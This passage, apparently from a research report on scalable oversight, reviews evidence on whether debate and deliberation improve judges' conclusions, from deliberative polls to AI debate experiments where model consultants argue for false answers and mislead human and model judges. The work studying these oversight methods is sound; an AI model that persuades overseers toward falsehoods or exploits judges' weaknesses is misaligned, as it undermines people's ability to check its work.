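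To use the DRI itself, the overseer needs a panel of more than three judges. The software package *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), which analyses deliberation surveys, includes a permutation test. The test shuffles the data thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled version scores at least as well as the real one. One way to shuffle is to reassign the judges' rankings among them at random. For Carol, Dan and Eve, three sets of ratings can be matched with three rankings in only six ways. Their final score of 0.8 is the best of the six, but chance would still produce it one time in six. Five judges allow 120 matches, which is enough to distinguish a good score from chance, and more judges would make the score less dependent on any one person's answers. The package applies a corrected formula unless the user asks for the original, so anyone comparing scores has to check which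 version produced them.

The overseer needs comparison groups as well as judges with different starting views. A second panel should answer the survey twice without hearing the debate, because the Uppsala control group moved by 0.12 without deliberating. A third panel could read the facts about the drug and the patients without the arguments.

Judges who read a transcript separately can't question each other's answers, unlike the citizens in the 19 forums. If their DRI rises, it is because Alice and Bob led them to connect the considerations and the options in similar ways. If the judges also met to discuss the case after the debate, surveying them before and after that meeting would separate the effect of the debate from the effect of their discussion.

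## When people deliberate, do better arguments lead to better conclusions?

Suppose Bob gives two complete justifications for the lottery, and Carol moves towards it after hearing him. An overseer would be justified in concluding that the debate improved her judgement only if good arguments change minds more than bad ones, the change is for the better, and the overseer can tell such a change from any other. Researchers have often tested whether argument quality predicts opinion change, and they usually find some connection. They have much less evidence that the new opinions are better.

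### Do well-justified arguments change more minds?

Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together to talk in small moderated groups and to question experts, and then survey them again. For EuroPolis, the 2009 poll in Brussels, Gerber and colleagues averaged the DQI scores for justification within each of 13 groups. They then measured how far 174 participants' views had shifted on an index of twelve immigration questions.

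People's views moved further in groups that justified their positions better (an estimated effect of 0.130 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.066). But a group's level of justification did not predict which way its members' views moved (0.008, with a standard error of 0.178). That makes sense, because people can give good reasons both for admitting more immigrants and for admitting fewer.

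Even the effect on the size of the shift is uncertain. The estimate is barely twice its standard error, and because each group has a single justification score, the score takes only 13 different values. David Sanders had earlier measured discussion quality at the same event using participants' own ratings, and found no significant effect on opinion change. Outside coders are probably better judges of justification than participants, who may rate a discussion highly because it was friendly, but the two analyses together are not strong evidence of an effect.

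Repetition can also change people's opinions. *Deliberative and non-deliberative persuasion* (Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2014) tested whether EuroPolis participants moved towards positions that speakers had backed with reasons or towards the position they heard most often. Reasons affected their opinions on giving legal status to irregular immigrants. Repetition, but not the quality of argument, affected their opinions on how far the European Union should be involved in immigration policy. So the same people may respond to reasons on one question and to repetition on another, even during a single weekend.

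Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, examined who was talking to whom. In January 2004, Americans met online by voice chat for five one-hour discussions of issues such as Iraq and free trade. Westwood analysed 264 participants in 15 groups. Coders scored 2,332 statements for justification and noted whether the speaker addressed the whole group or replied to one person. About 75% of the statements aimed at one person contained at least one complete justification, compared with 41% of those aimed at the group.

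Westwood then counted the justified statements each participant received from people more liberal or more conservative than they were on the issue. Each justified statement from a more liberal peer predicted a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Each one from a more conservative peer predicted a smaller shift in the conservative direction, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the four issues. These effects were more consistent than those of learning facts or starting far from the rest of the group.

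But Westwood counted only justified statements. People may have changed their opinions because someone spoke to them directly, whether or not the speaker gave reasons. Speakers may also have picked out people who already seemed to be wavering. To show that the reasons mattered, he would have had to compare justified and unjustified replies to similar people.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, come closer to making this comparison. They studied a 2021 event in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities met online in 116 groups to discuss eight proposals, including a wealth tax and a national popular vote for president. Language models scored 6,232 statements for support of the proposal (from 0 to 2), and for justification and novelty (each from 1 to 5). The researchers then predicted how far each group's average opinion of a proposal would shift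 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their equation includes the terms

1.60*S* − 0.03*J* + 0.03*N* + 0.47*SJ* − 0.12*SN*,

where *S*, *J* and *N* are the group's average support, justification and novelty, each measured from the overall average. It also adjusts for the group's initial opinion, the topic and the number of statements.

If one group voices half a point more support than another, and both have average justification scores, the equation predicts that the first group's opinion will rise by 0.8 points more. The predicted difference is about 1.0 points when both groups score one point above average for justification, and about 0.6 when both score one point below. The pattern also held for participants who said nothing about the proposal, and their own speeches could not have created the link between what the group said and what they came to think.

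Goyal and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that giving reasons may matter more than introducing new ideas. The estimate for novelty (−0.12) has a standard error of 0.29, so it is compatible with a moderate positive effect. If the estimates for novelty and justification are roughly independent, the difference between them is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

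The study's measure of justification is also unusual. The model scored whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", whereas the DQI gives a low score to a speaker who offers only an illustration. The study may therefore have found that anecdotes persuade people, which is less reassuring to an overseer than finding that better arguments do.

A smaller event in Japan, which Goyal and colleagues cite, supports this but also complicates it. Sixty-five people in eight groups discussed who should decide whether a nuclear power plant could restart. The share of statements that gave reasons had no consistent effect on how far people's opinions changed. In groups that told more personal stories, people changed their minds more about trusting the usual decision-makers but less about the role of the national interest. With only eight groups, either result could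 easily be due to chance.

None of these studies experimentally varied argument quality, so the groups that argued better may also have contained more open-minded people, who change their opinions more. Reasons seem likely to have some influence, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the opinion change they caused.

### Discussions that were better and changed less

Experiments that changed how people discussed an issue had different results. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had 122 students in Geneva discuss whether long-term foreign residents should be able to vote and stand for office. The students talked for 75 minutes in twelve groups, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three formats. In the first, everyone began by stating and defending a position. In the second, they discussed the relevant principles and facts for about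 40 minutes before taking sides. In the third, they only introduced themselves at the start, and the moderator asked them not to take a position yet.

| Opening instruction | Average shift in opinion (0–10 scale) | Gain in factual knowledge | Speeches with no content | Influence of the group's initial opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and defend a position | 1.03 | yes | 7% | 0.17 |
| Discuss principles and facts first | 1.20 | yes | 15% | 0.49 |
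| Introduce yourself only | 1.83 | no | 16% | 1.14 |

The last column shows how much more favourably a student's view shifted for each extra point of support among the other members before the discussion. Only the figure of 1.14 is statistically significant. In that format, the model predicts that a student would become more favourable to foreigners' rights if the typical other member had started above 7.7 out of 10, and less favourable otherwise. The students who changed their minds most had therefore learned nothing measurable and were the most influenced by the other members' initial views.

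An overseer who used opinion change as a sign of good deliberation would have chosen the worst of these discussions. Baccaro and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between opinion change and quality, but their results fit one only partly. The groups that began with principles and facts produced about as many empty speeches as those that began with introductions, yet their opinions changed much less. The share of positions that came with a justification did not differ significantly between formats, and each format had only four groups.

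The students whose opinions changed least did not necessarily have the most considered ones. Psychologists have found that people who commit themselves publicly to a position tend to stick to it, partly to save face. A student who had just defended voting rights in front of nine others may have kept that position for this reason, and learned facts in order to win the argument. This could also explain why the Geneva and EuroPolis results seem to conflict. Good reasons may persuade people in general, but an opening round of speeches may both improve the reasons and make people less willing to be persuaded by them.

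Baccaro and colleagues also counted arguments in favour of foreigners' rights as evidence of a better discussion, because students who make them are considering other people's interests. They note that the students whose views changed most turned against those rights, contrary to what most political philosophers conclude. A student who believes that voting should depend on citizenship could fairly object that this measure assumes the answer to the question under discussion. The measures of knowledge and group influence do not have this problem.

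In the chatbot experiment by Li and colleagues, talking to a chatbot beforehand improved discussion but did not increase opinion change. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking to the chatbot, watching an unrelated video or writing down their thoughts. The chatbot asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The policies discussed were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition and an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Groups that had used the chatbot also scored higher on the DQI than those that had prepared by writing.

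From start to finish, though, participants' ratings moved by almost the same amount on a seven-point scale: 0.73 points in the chatbot group, 0.76 in the writing group and 0.79 in the video group. The groups differed only in when their ratings changed. Before the discussion started, 30% of those who talked to the chatbot had changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then caught up by moving more during the discussion. Li and colleagues mention a similar finding from earlier research on citizens' juries, where attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected than while they discussed the issue together.

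This experiment is the best evidence that argument quality and opinion change can vary separately, because the researchers assigned the preparation at random and had hundreds of groups. It doesn't cleanly test whether better arguments persuade, since some of the opinion change among people in the best discussions had happened before they started talking. Gemma 4 was also both the chatbot and the scorer, so participants may have picked up ways of talking that it rates highly, although human coders' total scores correlated well with its own.

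The chatbot helped only in groups whose members started on opposite sides. In the 88 groups without such disagreement, discussion quality was generally lower and was similar after all three kinds of preparation. Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did, perhaps because people who reason by themselves mostly collect support for what they already think.

Li and colleagues say they do not treat a change of belief as good or bad in itself. That is the right attitude, but it means their experiment can't show whether participants ended up with better views on Medicaid.

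### Experiments with moral arguments

Most of the policies in these studies involve so many facts that it is hard to tell whether anyone's values changed. Experiments on charitable giving use the simpler moral question of how much of their own money people should give to help strangers. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, gave online participants a philosophical argument for donating, a story about a child helped by donations, both, or a neutral text such as a passage from a physics textbook. In three of the four experiments, participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could give some of it away. The story consistently raised donations, while the arguments had weaker and less reliable effects.

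The arguments may not have been good enough. Schwitzgebel and his collaborators held a contest for better ones, described in his blog post *what types of argument convince people* (2024). They received 90 entries, mostly from philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer pointed out that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and then asked readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight.

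*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports two tests of these arguments. In the first, 2,161 people read either a neutral text or one of five promising arguments. Those who read an argument donated about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus. In the second, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 arguments. The most effective mentioned children, described the specific results of a donation or stressed that a small sum could do a lot of good. Addressing counterarguments predicted donations less well, as did appeals to the equal worth of people and to the reader's own good luck.

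So moral arguments can change what people do with real money, but deliberation researchers would not count the features that worked best as signs of quality. The DQI gives up to three points for taking counterarguments seriously and none for mentioning a child. If one of the hospital's forty patients were a six-year-old, a debater trained to win would soon learn to mention her, whichever policy it was defending.

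Donations can't show whether readers responded to the mention of children because a child who goes blind loses more years of sight than an adult does, or because the thought of a child moved them. The first may be a good reason to give more, and an argument isn't bad merely because it is moving. The winning argument also includes a striking fact, the price of saving someone's sight, so readers who gave more may have kept the same values and learned that their money went further than they had thought.

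People also change their moral judgements when they talk to each other. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked live crowds in two countries to rate how acceptable various controversial actions were. The two studies had 3,288 and 582 participants. Participants answered alone, then discussed the cases in groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. The researchers found that groups reached agreement through mediation, and that people they call "confident grays", who held a moderate view and were sure of it, played an important part.

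This explains agreement by who was in the group and how confident they were, but doesn't measure what they said. A confident moderate might have persuaded the others that the case had two sides, or only offered a number halfway between theirs. Agreement on a rating of 5 out of 10 would look the same in both cases. AI debate usually has no moderate, since Alice and Bob each defend one answer. Carol might take a middle position herself, but neither debater would help her work out whether it made sense.

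Groups may also lean towards particular moral answers. According to *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, earlier research suggests that groups are more willing than individuals to support an action that breaks a moral rule but produces the best outcome. Discussion could make people care more about the outcome, or it could make them more comfortable breaking the rule because others share the responsibility, and the verdicts alone can't distinguish these explanations. A supporter of Alice's ranking might see the first effect as evidence of clearer thinking, but would find it hard to see the second that way.

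### Like-minded groups

The best-known reason to distrust changes of opinion after discussion is group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded groups to move towards extremes, which Cass Sunstein described in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002). For example, if every member of a hospital committee leans towards prioritising patients by survival score, each will know some reasons for doing so that others don't. In discussion, they all hear new arguments for the policy and almost none against it. Members who want the others' approval may also try to sound at least as committed as everyone else. They finish the discussion more confident in the policy than when they started.

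Every speech in this committee could contain two complete justifications and treat the poorer patients with respect, and the selection of arguments would still distort the result. Coders can't detect this by scoring one speech at a time. Polarisation is therefore a stronger objection to the overseer's inference than crude conformity, because here people respond to reasons, as they should, and still go wrong.

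Defenders of deliberative polling reply that they design their groups to avoid the conditions Sunstein describes. They choose participants at random and assign them to groups at random, supply arguments from both sides, and use moderators. They also don't ask participants to reach a joint decision, which removes one source of pressure to conform. At EuroPolis, Gerber and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards their group's average initial opinion. In the American poll, Westwood found that, on average, participants became more extreme on 2.4 of nine issues, became more moderate on 2.2, and did not move on the rest.

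These replies are convincing for deliberative polls, but the evidence on deliberation more generally is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 review of eighty papers, in which about as many reported more polarisation after deliberation as reported less. Researchers also define polarisation in at least nine ways. Some mean a wider spread of opinions across a population, and others mean a whole group moving further in the direction it already leaned, which can happen while its members come to agree more.

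Goyal and colleagues add evidence from two large online polls organised with Meta. One poll, in 2022, asked 6,342 participants in 32 countries about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. After deliberation, opinions were more spread out on 28 of 71 questions and less spread out on the other 43. In a control group that answered the survey twice without deliberating, opinions became less spread out on 69 of the 71. Without a control group, a researcher could easily credit deliberation with bringing opinions closer together, even though answering the same questions twice would have had that effect.

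Even like-minded groups do not always become more extreme. In the *Deliberation and Polarization* experiments, participants decided how to divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. The researchers put some people in groups that already agreed and others in mixed groups. Discussion moved both kinds of group towards a fair division. Selfish members of mixed groups changed most, keeping less for themselves, while generous people kept slightly more.

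These effects disappeared when the participants went back to deciding alone. They may have gone along with a group norm they didn't share, or accepted the reasons at the time and found them less compelling once their own money was at stake again. Either way, someone who measured their choices only within the group would have thought deliberation had made them fairer. Carol's verdict immediately after a debate could also be temporary.

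*The Dark Side of Morality* suggests that polarisation on moral questions may also depend on how people think about morality. People who regard moral truth as something to discover will think that those who disagree are wrong, and will see little reason to compromise. The paper argues that there is some reason to prefer the view that people settle moral issues by negotiation. This hypothesis still needs testing. The negotiation view may also have a drawback, since the hidden-profile experiments suggest that judges who think the lottery question has no right answer may be less careful about the facts.

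### Which of these results are about values?

Researchers rarely design these studies to separate changes in factual belief from changes in values, but some of the questions they asked are clearly more about one than the other.

| Study | What people judged | Facts or values |
|---|---|---|
| Baccaro and colleagues | a quiz on foreigners' rights | facts |
| Westwood | whether more free trade means more jobs | mostly facts |
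| Westwood | whether protecting existing jobs matters more than lower prices and new jobs | mostly values |
| Baccaro and colleagues | whether foreign residents should be able to vote | mostly values |
| Navajas and colleagues | whether a controversial action is acceptable | mostly values |
| *Deliberation and Polarization* | how to share money with a refugee organisation | mostly values |
| *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* | how much to donate | cannot separate |
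| Gerber and colleagues (both studies) | immigration policy | cannot separate |
| Goyal and colleagues | electoral, climate and economic reforms | cannot separate |
| Li and colleagues | three US policies | cannot separate |

Westwood's two trade questions allow a rough comparison between a question of fact and a question of value. A justified statement from a more liberal peer predicted a shift of 0.21 points on whether free trade creates jobs, and 0.32 points on whether protecting existing jobs should take priority. So there's no sign in his data that argument moves people only on matters of fact. But a person could come to favour protecting jobs without changing their values, if someone convinced them that factories were about to close.

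The free-trade question also shows why persuasion is weak evidence of improvement. Justified statements from liberal and conservative peers moved people in opposite directions. Whether more free trade means more jobs is a factual question, so unless the truth lies between the two camps, those statements moved some participants away from it.

One possible way to tell whether deliberation improved people's opinions is to check whether those who learned more were more likely to change their minds. Westwood found almost no connection between the two, and in one case those who learned more moved less. However, 24 of the 31 questions in his general knowledge test asked which candidates supported which policies, and people can learn that without learning anything about whether the policies work. Westwood also points out that the issues were famous and partisan, and that many people already had firm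 opinions on them. Learning may matter more on an obscure question that few people have thought much about, such as how to allocate ten courses of a drug.

Researchers can better separate facts from values by asking people about their considerations as well as their conclusions, as they do for the DRI. The Bloomfield Track jurors changed their preferences about the road far more than their ratings of the considerations, which suggests that deliberation helped them apply values they already had.

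### Telling improvement from other kinds of change

Goyal and colleagues propose a new measure, opinion mixing, which they think may show whether people have really reconsidered. They rank participants by how much they support a proposal, before and after deliberation, and compare the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs.

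Suppose Carol, Dan and Eve rate the lottery 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If the debate changes their ratings to 4, 5 and 6, every pair keeps its order and *τ* is 1. If it changes them to 5, 4 and 6, Carol and Dan swap places and *τ* is 1/3. The average and spread of the ratings are the same in both cases. Everyone may have drifted towards the middle in the first case, but Carol and Dan must have responded differently to what they heard in the second.

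In the 2022 poll with Meta, *τ* was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group on 69 of 71 questions. A second poll in 2023, about generative AI, gave a similar result on 41 of 44. The effect is consistent but small. For the typical question in 2022, *τ* was 0.25 after deliberation and 0.30 in the control group. Since *τ* is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% in the control group. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened just because people answered the survey again.

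A low *τ* is also ambiguous. If deliberation confused everyone so much that they answered at random, *τ* would fall to about zero, the level of mixing expected by chance. The control group accounts for people's ordinary inconsistency between surveys, but not for confusion caused by the discussion. Suppose Carol moved towards the lottery because Bob corrected a survival figure, while Dan moved away from it because Alice told him a sad story. Their swap would count towards mixing, but no one could tell which of them had improved.

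Testing for conformity is more useful because it can reveal a fault that both sides would recognise. Students in Geneva became more or less favourable to foreigners' voting rights depending on the group they were randomly assigned to, and neither supporters nor opponents of those rights could be happy with opinions formed that way. But passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because people can be swayed in other ways. EuroPolis participants did not follow their group's average, yet on one of their two questions they followed whatever they had heard most often.

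EuroPolis also shows that a group's average scores can hide problems in its discussion. Working-class participants from Central and Eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justifications in the recorded discussions. Across all participants, those with lower scores for deliberative ability were somewhat more likely to say that they had kept thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react (a correlation of −0.28). If minds change mainly in response to polished arguments, people who don't speak that way will have less influence, even when they know something important. Gerber and colleagues did find that the most skilled speakers changed their own opinions as much as anyone and did not pull others towards their initial views. That is encouraging, but the group still didn't hear what the quieter participants held back.

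A more direct experiment would vary the quality of the argument. Researchers could randomly assign some judges to read Bob's full case for the lottery, and others to read the same facts and conclusion without the reasoning that connects them. They would then check for mistakes that supporters of both policies would recognise, such as a false belief about kidney failure or a verdict that changes with a patient's name. If the judges who read the reasoning made fewer of these mistakes, researchers could fairly conclude that the argument had improved their judgement. If those judges only chose the lottery more often, the argument would have persuaded them, but researchers still wouldn't know whether they were right to be persuaded.

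## Does AI debate help judges when the correct answer is known?

When researchers have an answer key, they can tell whether a debate corrected judges or only persuaded them. They ask each judge for a verdict before and after the arguments and compare both with the key. If a debate only persuades, judges who started out right and judges who started out wrong should change their verdicts about equally often. If it helps judges see which side is right, a larger share of those who started out wrong should change their verdicts.

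In the first experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a consultant, though debate had no advantage when the debaters were GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made their model debaters more persuasive by choosing the best of 16 drafts of each speech. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. But debaters who can quote a hidden text give the judge evidence as well as arguments. Kenton and colleagues also tested questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge, a weaker model, saw everything the debaters saw. Judges were still more accurate with debate than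 with consultancy, but not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone.

### Judges with beliefs about COVID-19

The judges in the short-story experiments had no opinion about the answers beforehand, but someone judging the hospital's lottery probably would. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited people based on their existing beliefs. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and selected 68. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

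The judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19, for example that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds of argument with GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions. The subject is politically charged, so a judge's politics might affect their answer. But experts had already checked the claims against journal articles, so answers could be marked right or wrong regardless of the judge's politics.

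| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helped mainstream judges more because they compare debate with consultancy, and that gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges gave up the right answer 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities are also more willing to trust an assistant that cites sources, but the experiment can't show this.

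The researchers ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which further weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is safer evidence because both figures come from the same people, before and after.

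Debate was less effective at correcting errors that judges held firmly. It corrected 62% of the wrong answers given with low confidence, 50% of those given with moderate confidence and 33% of those given with high confidence. Irving and colleagues had asked in 2018 whether any reply could change the mind of a judge who already believed a falsehood. Here replies sometimes did, though usually not when the judge was highly confident.

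Judges' confidence also became slightly more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score,

*B* = mean (*c* − *o*)²,

where *c* is the judge's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. So after a debate, the judges' confidence was only a little more informative than saying 50% every time, and after a consultancy it was worse than that.

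The researchers then had GPT-4o act as the judge, giving it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the people in the first study. These persona-based judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges. But in debates, the persona-based judges agreed with the people they were imitating only 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the model without a persona. So the personas made the model more accurate but no better at imitating people. This would matter a lot if the model were supposed to judge the hospital's policy by a particular person's values, though it hardly matters for a claim about masks.

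Rahman and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy on claims about climate change, using only model judges. Debate again gave steadier results. A consultant arguing for the truth could raise the judges' accuracy more than debate did, but one arguing for a falsehood lowered it sharply.

### Judges of unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that few people know or care much about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Judges first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Then they chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research into them and gave up. After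 reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges began with the wrong general belief.

The five experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from the 92 who answered a question, judged a debate about it alone, and then answered it again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which would be unlikely if they were switching at random (*p* = 0.028 after adjusting for the number of tests). Of the 80 people who talked to a consultant, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

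The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have tended to rise even if people had learned nothing and guessed again. Guessing can't explain the whole rise, though, because guessers would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. A more serious limitation is that the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference between the final scores of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy.

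Judges who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% correct, while those who began with the right one went from 62% to 70%. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own. The mistaken judges also had more room to improve, and even after the debate their accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

The published figures from both human studies make it possible to work out how many judges each method corrected and how many it misled:

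| Study and method | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of the judges who were initially wrong as debate did. Debate's advantage was that it misled far fewer of the judges who were already right. This makes sense because in a debate the opponent can point out the flaw in a false argument, while a judge facing a consultant has to find it alone. In the hospital case, this suggests that Alice might help mainly by stopping Bob from talking Carol out of a true belief.

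Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned carried over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, someone who learns from the flight ban debate that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it.

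The researchers say the benefit appears to transfer, but they have not established this. The adjusted *p*-value is 1.0. Even without the adjustment, 89 coin tosses would land at least that far from an even split about one time in seven. The researchers also note that judges who answered a new question were about as accurate as those who answered the same question again. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the benefit could have shrunk considerably without the experiment detecting it.

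The answer key may contain errors, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts verify them. For example, they count as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs. An expert could dispute this, depending on what counts as an organ.

### Three judges instead of one

To test whether several judges would do better than one, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three after the experiments ended. The members of each group had read the same debate but voted separately. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy of any human arrangement they tested.

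Most of that rise came from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that three independent judges of that ability will reach the right majority verdict 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Before the debate, slightly fewer than half the judges were right, and voting did not help, as the formula also predicts. Weighted voting produced the right verdict in only two more of the 72 groups than simple voting did.

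Discussion added even less. In one of those three experiments, 127 participants read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate, although the rise isn't significant after adjustment. After the discussion, accuracy was 62%, but average confidence had risen from 66 to 71 out of 100. An overseer who measured only confidence would have thought the discussion had helped.

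### Model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several language models, most of which already knew many of the answers.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, by far the smallest of these models, would have done much better without any arguments.

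To get judges who started out wrong, the researchers instructed the models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, so the debate seems to have moved it slightly further toward the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to compare with the human ones because the human judges really believed what they said, while the models were told to answer from an assigned perspective and also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its original answer may have been following the first instruction.

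Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. This would explain why model judges gained a lot in the hidden-text experiments but little in theirs.

Adding more model judges did not solve the problem. Weighted voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could easily be chance, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. When the researchers made three copies discuss the case until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of three that did not have to agree, a lone correct copy switched to the majority's answer more often (26%) than a lone incorrect one (18%).

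Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and so do different models, to some extent. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%. The paper explains this with a formula for the variance of a panel's error,

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*,

where *K* is the number of judges, ε is how often each one errs and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If three judges err independently, *ρ* is 0 and the variance is a third of a single judge's. If *ρ* is 0.8, it is still 87% of a single judge's, and the second and third judges are nearly wasted.

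Mixing models may help. When Carro and colleagues formed a panel of seven judges from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But the judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or of personas made the difference.

### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) proposed a more specific condition for success. In its experiments, a strong model writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the answer and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic has no hidden text to reveal.

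The comparison method is open consultancy, in which a model defends the answer it gave, with no critic. This is harder to beat than consultancy in which the model has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends considering open consultancy as a baseline for tests of oversight, and testing whether more time helps judges whose prior belief is wrong.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models and scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. One of the 14-point gains fell to seven points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges recognising more of the wrong answers, which matters for training because accepting bad work rewards the model for producing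 it.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. When the model gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% of the time after debate.

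*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives a programming example of how a critic can help. The program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program rejected a request only when *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a request for three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the total could not be less than 5, and rejected the program. Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018 that debate would work this way, with the judge able to check a flaw it could not find itself.

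In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when *n* was 0. The warning was clear and easy to check, but the judge dismissed it, saying that the program handled this case separately, though it contained no such code.

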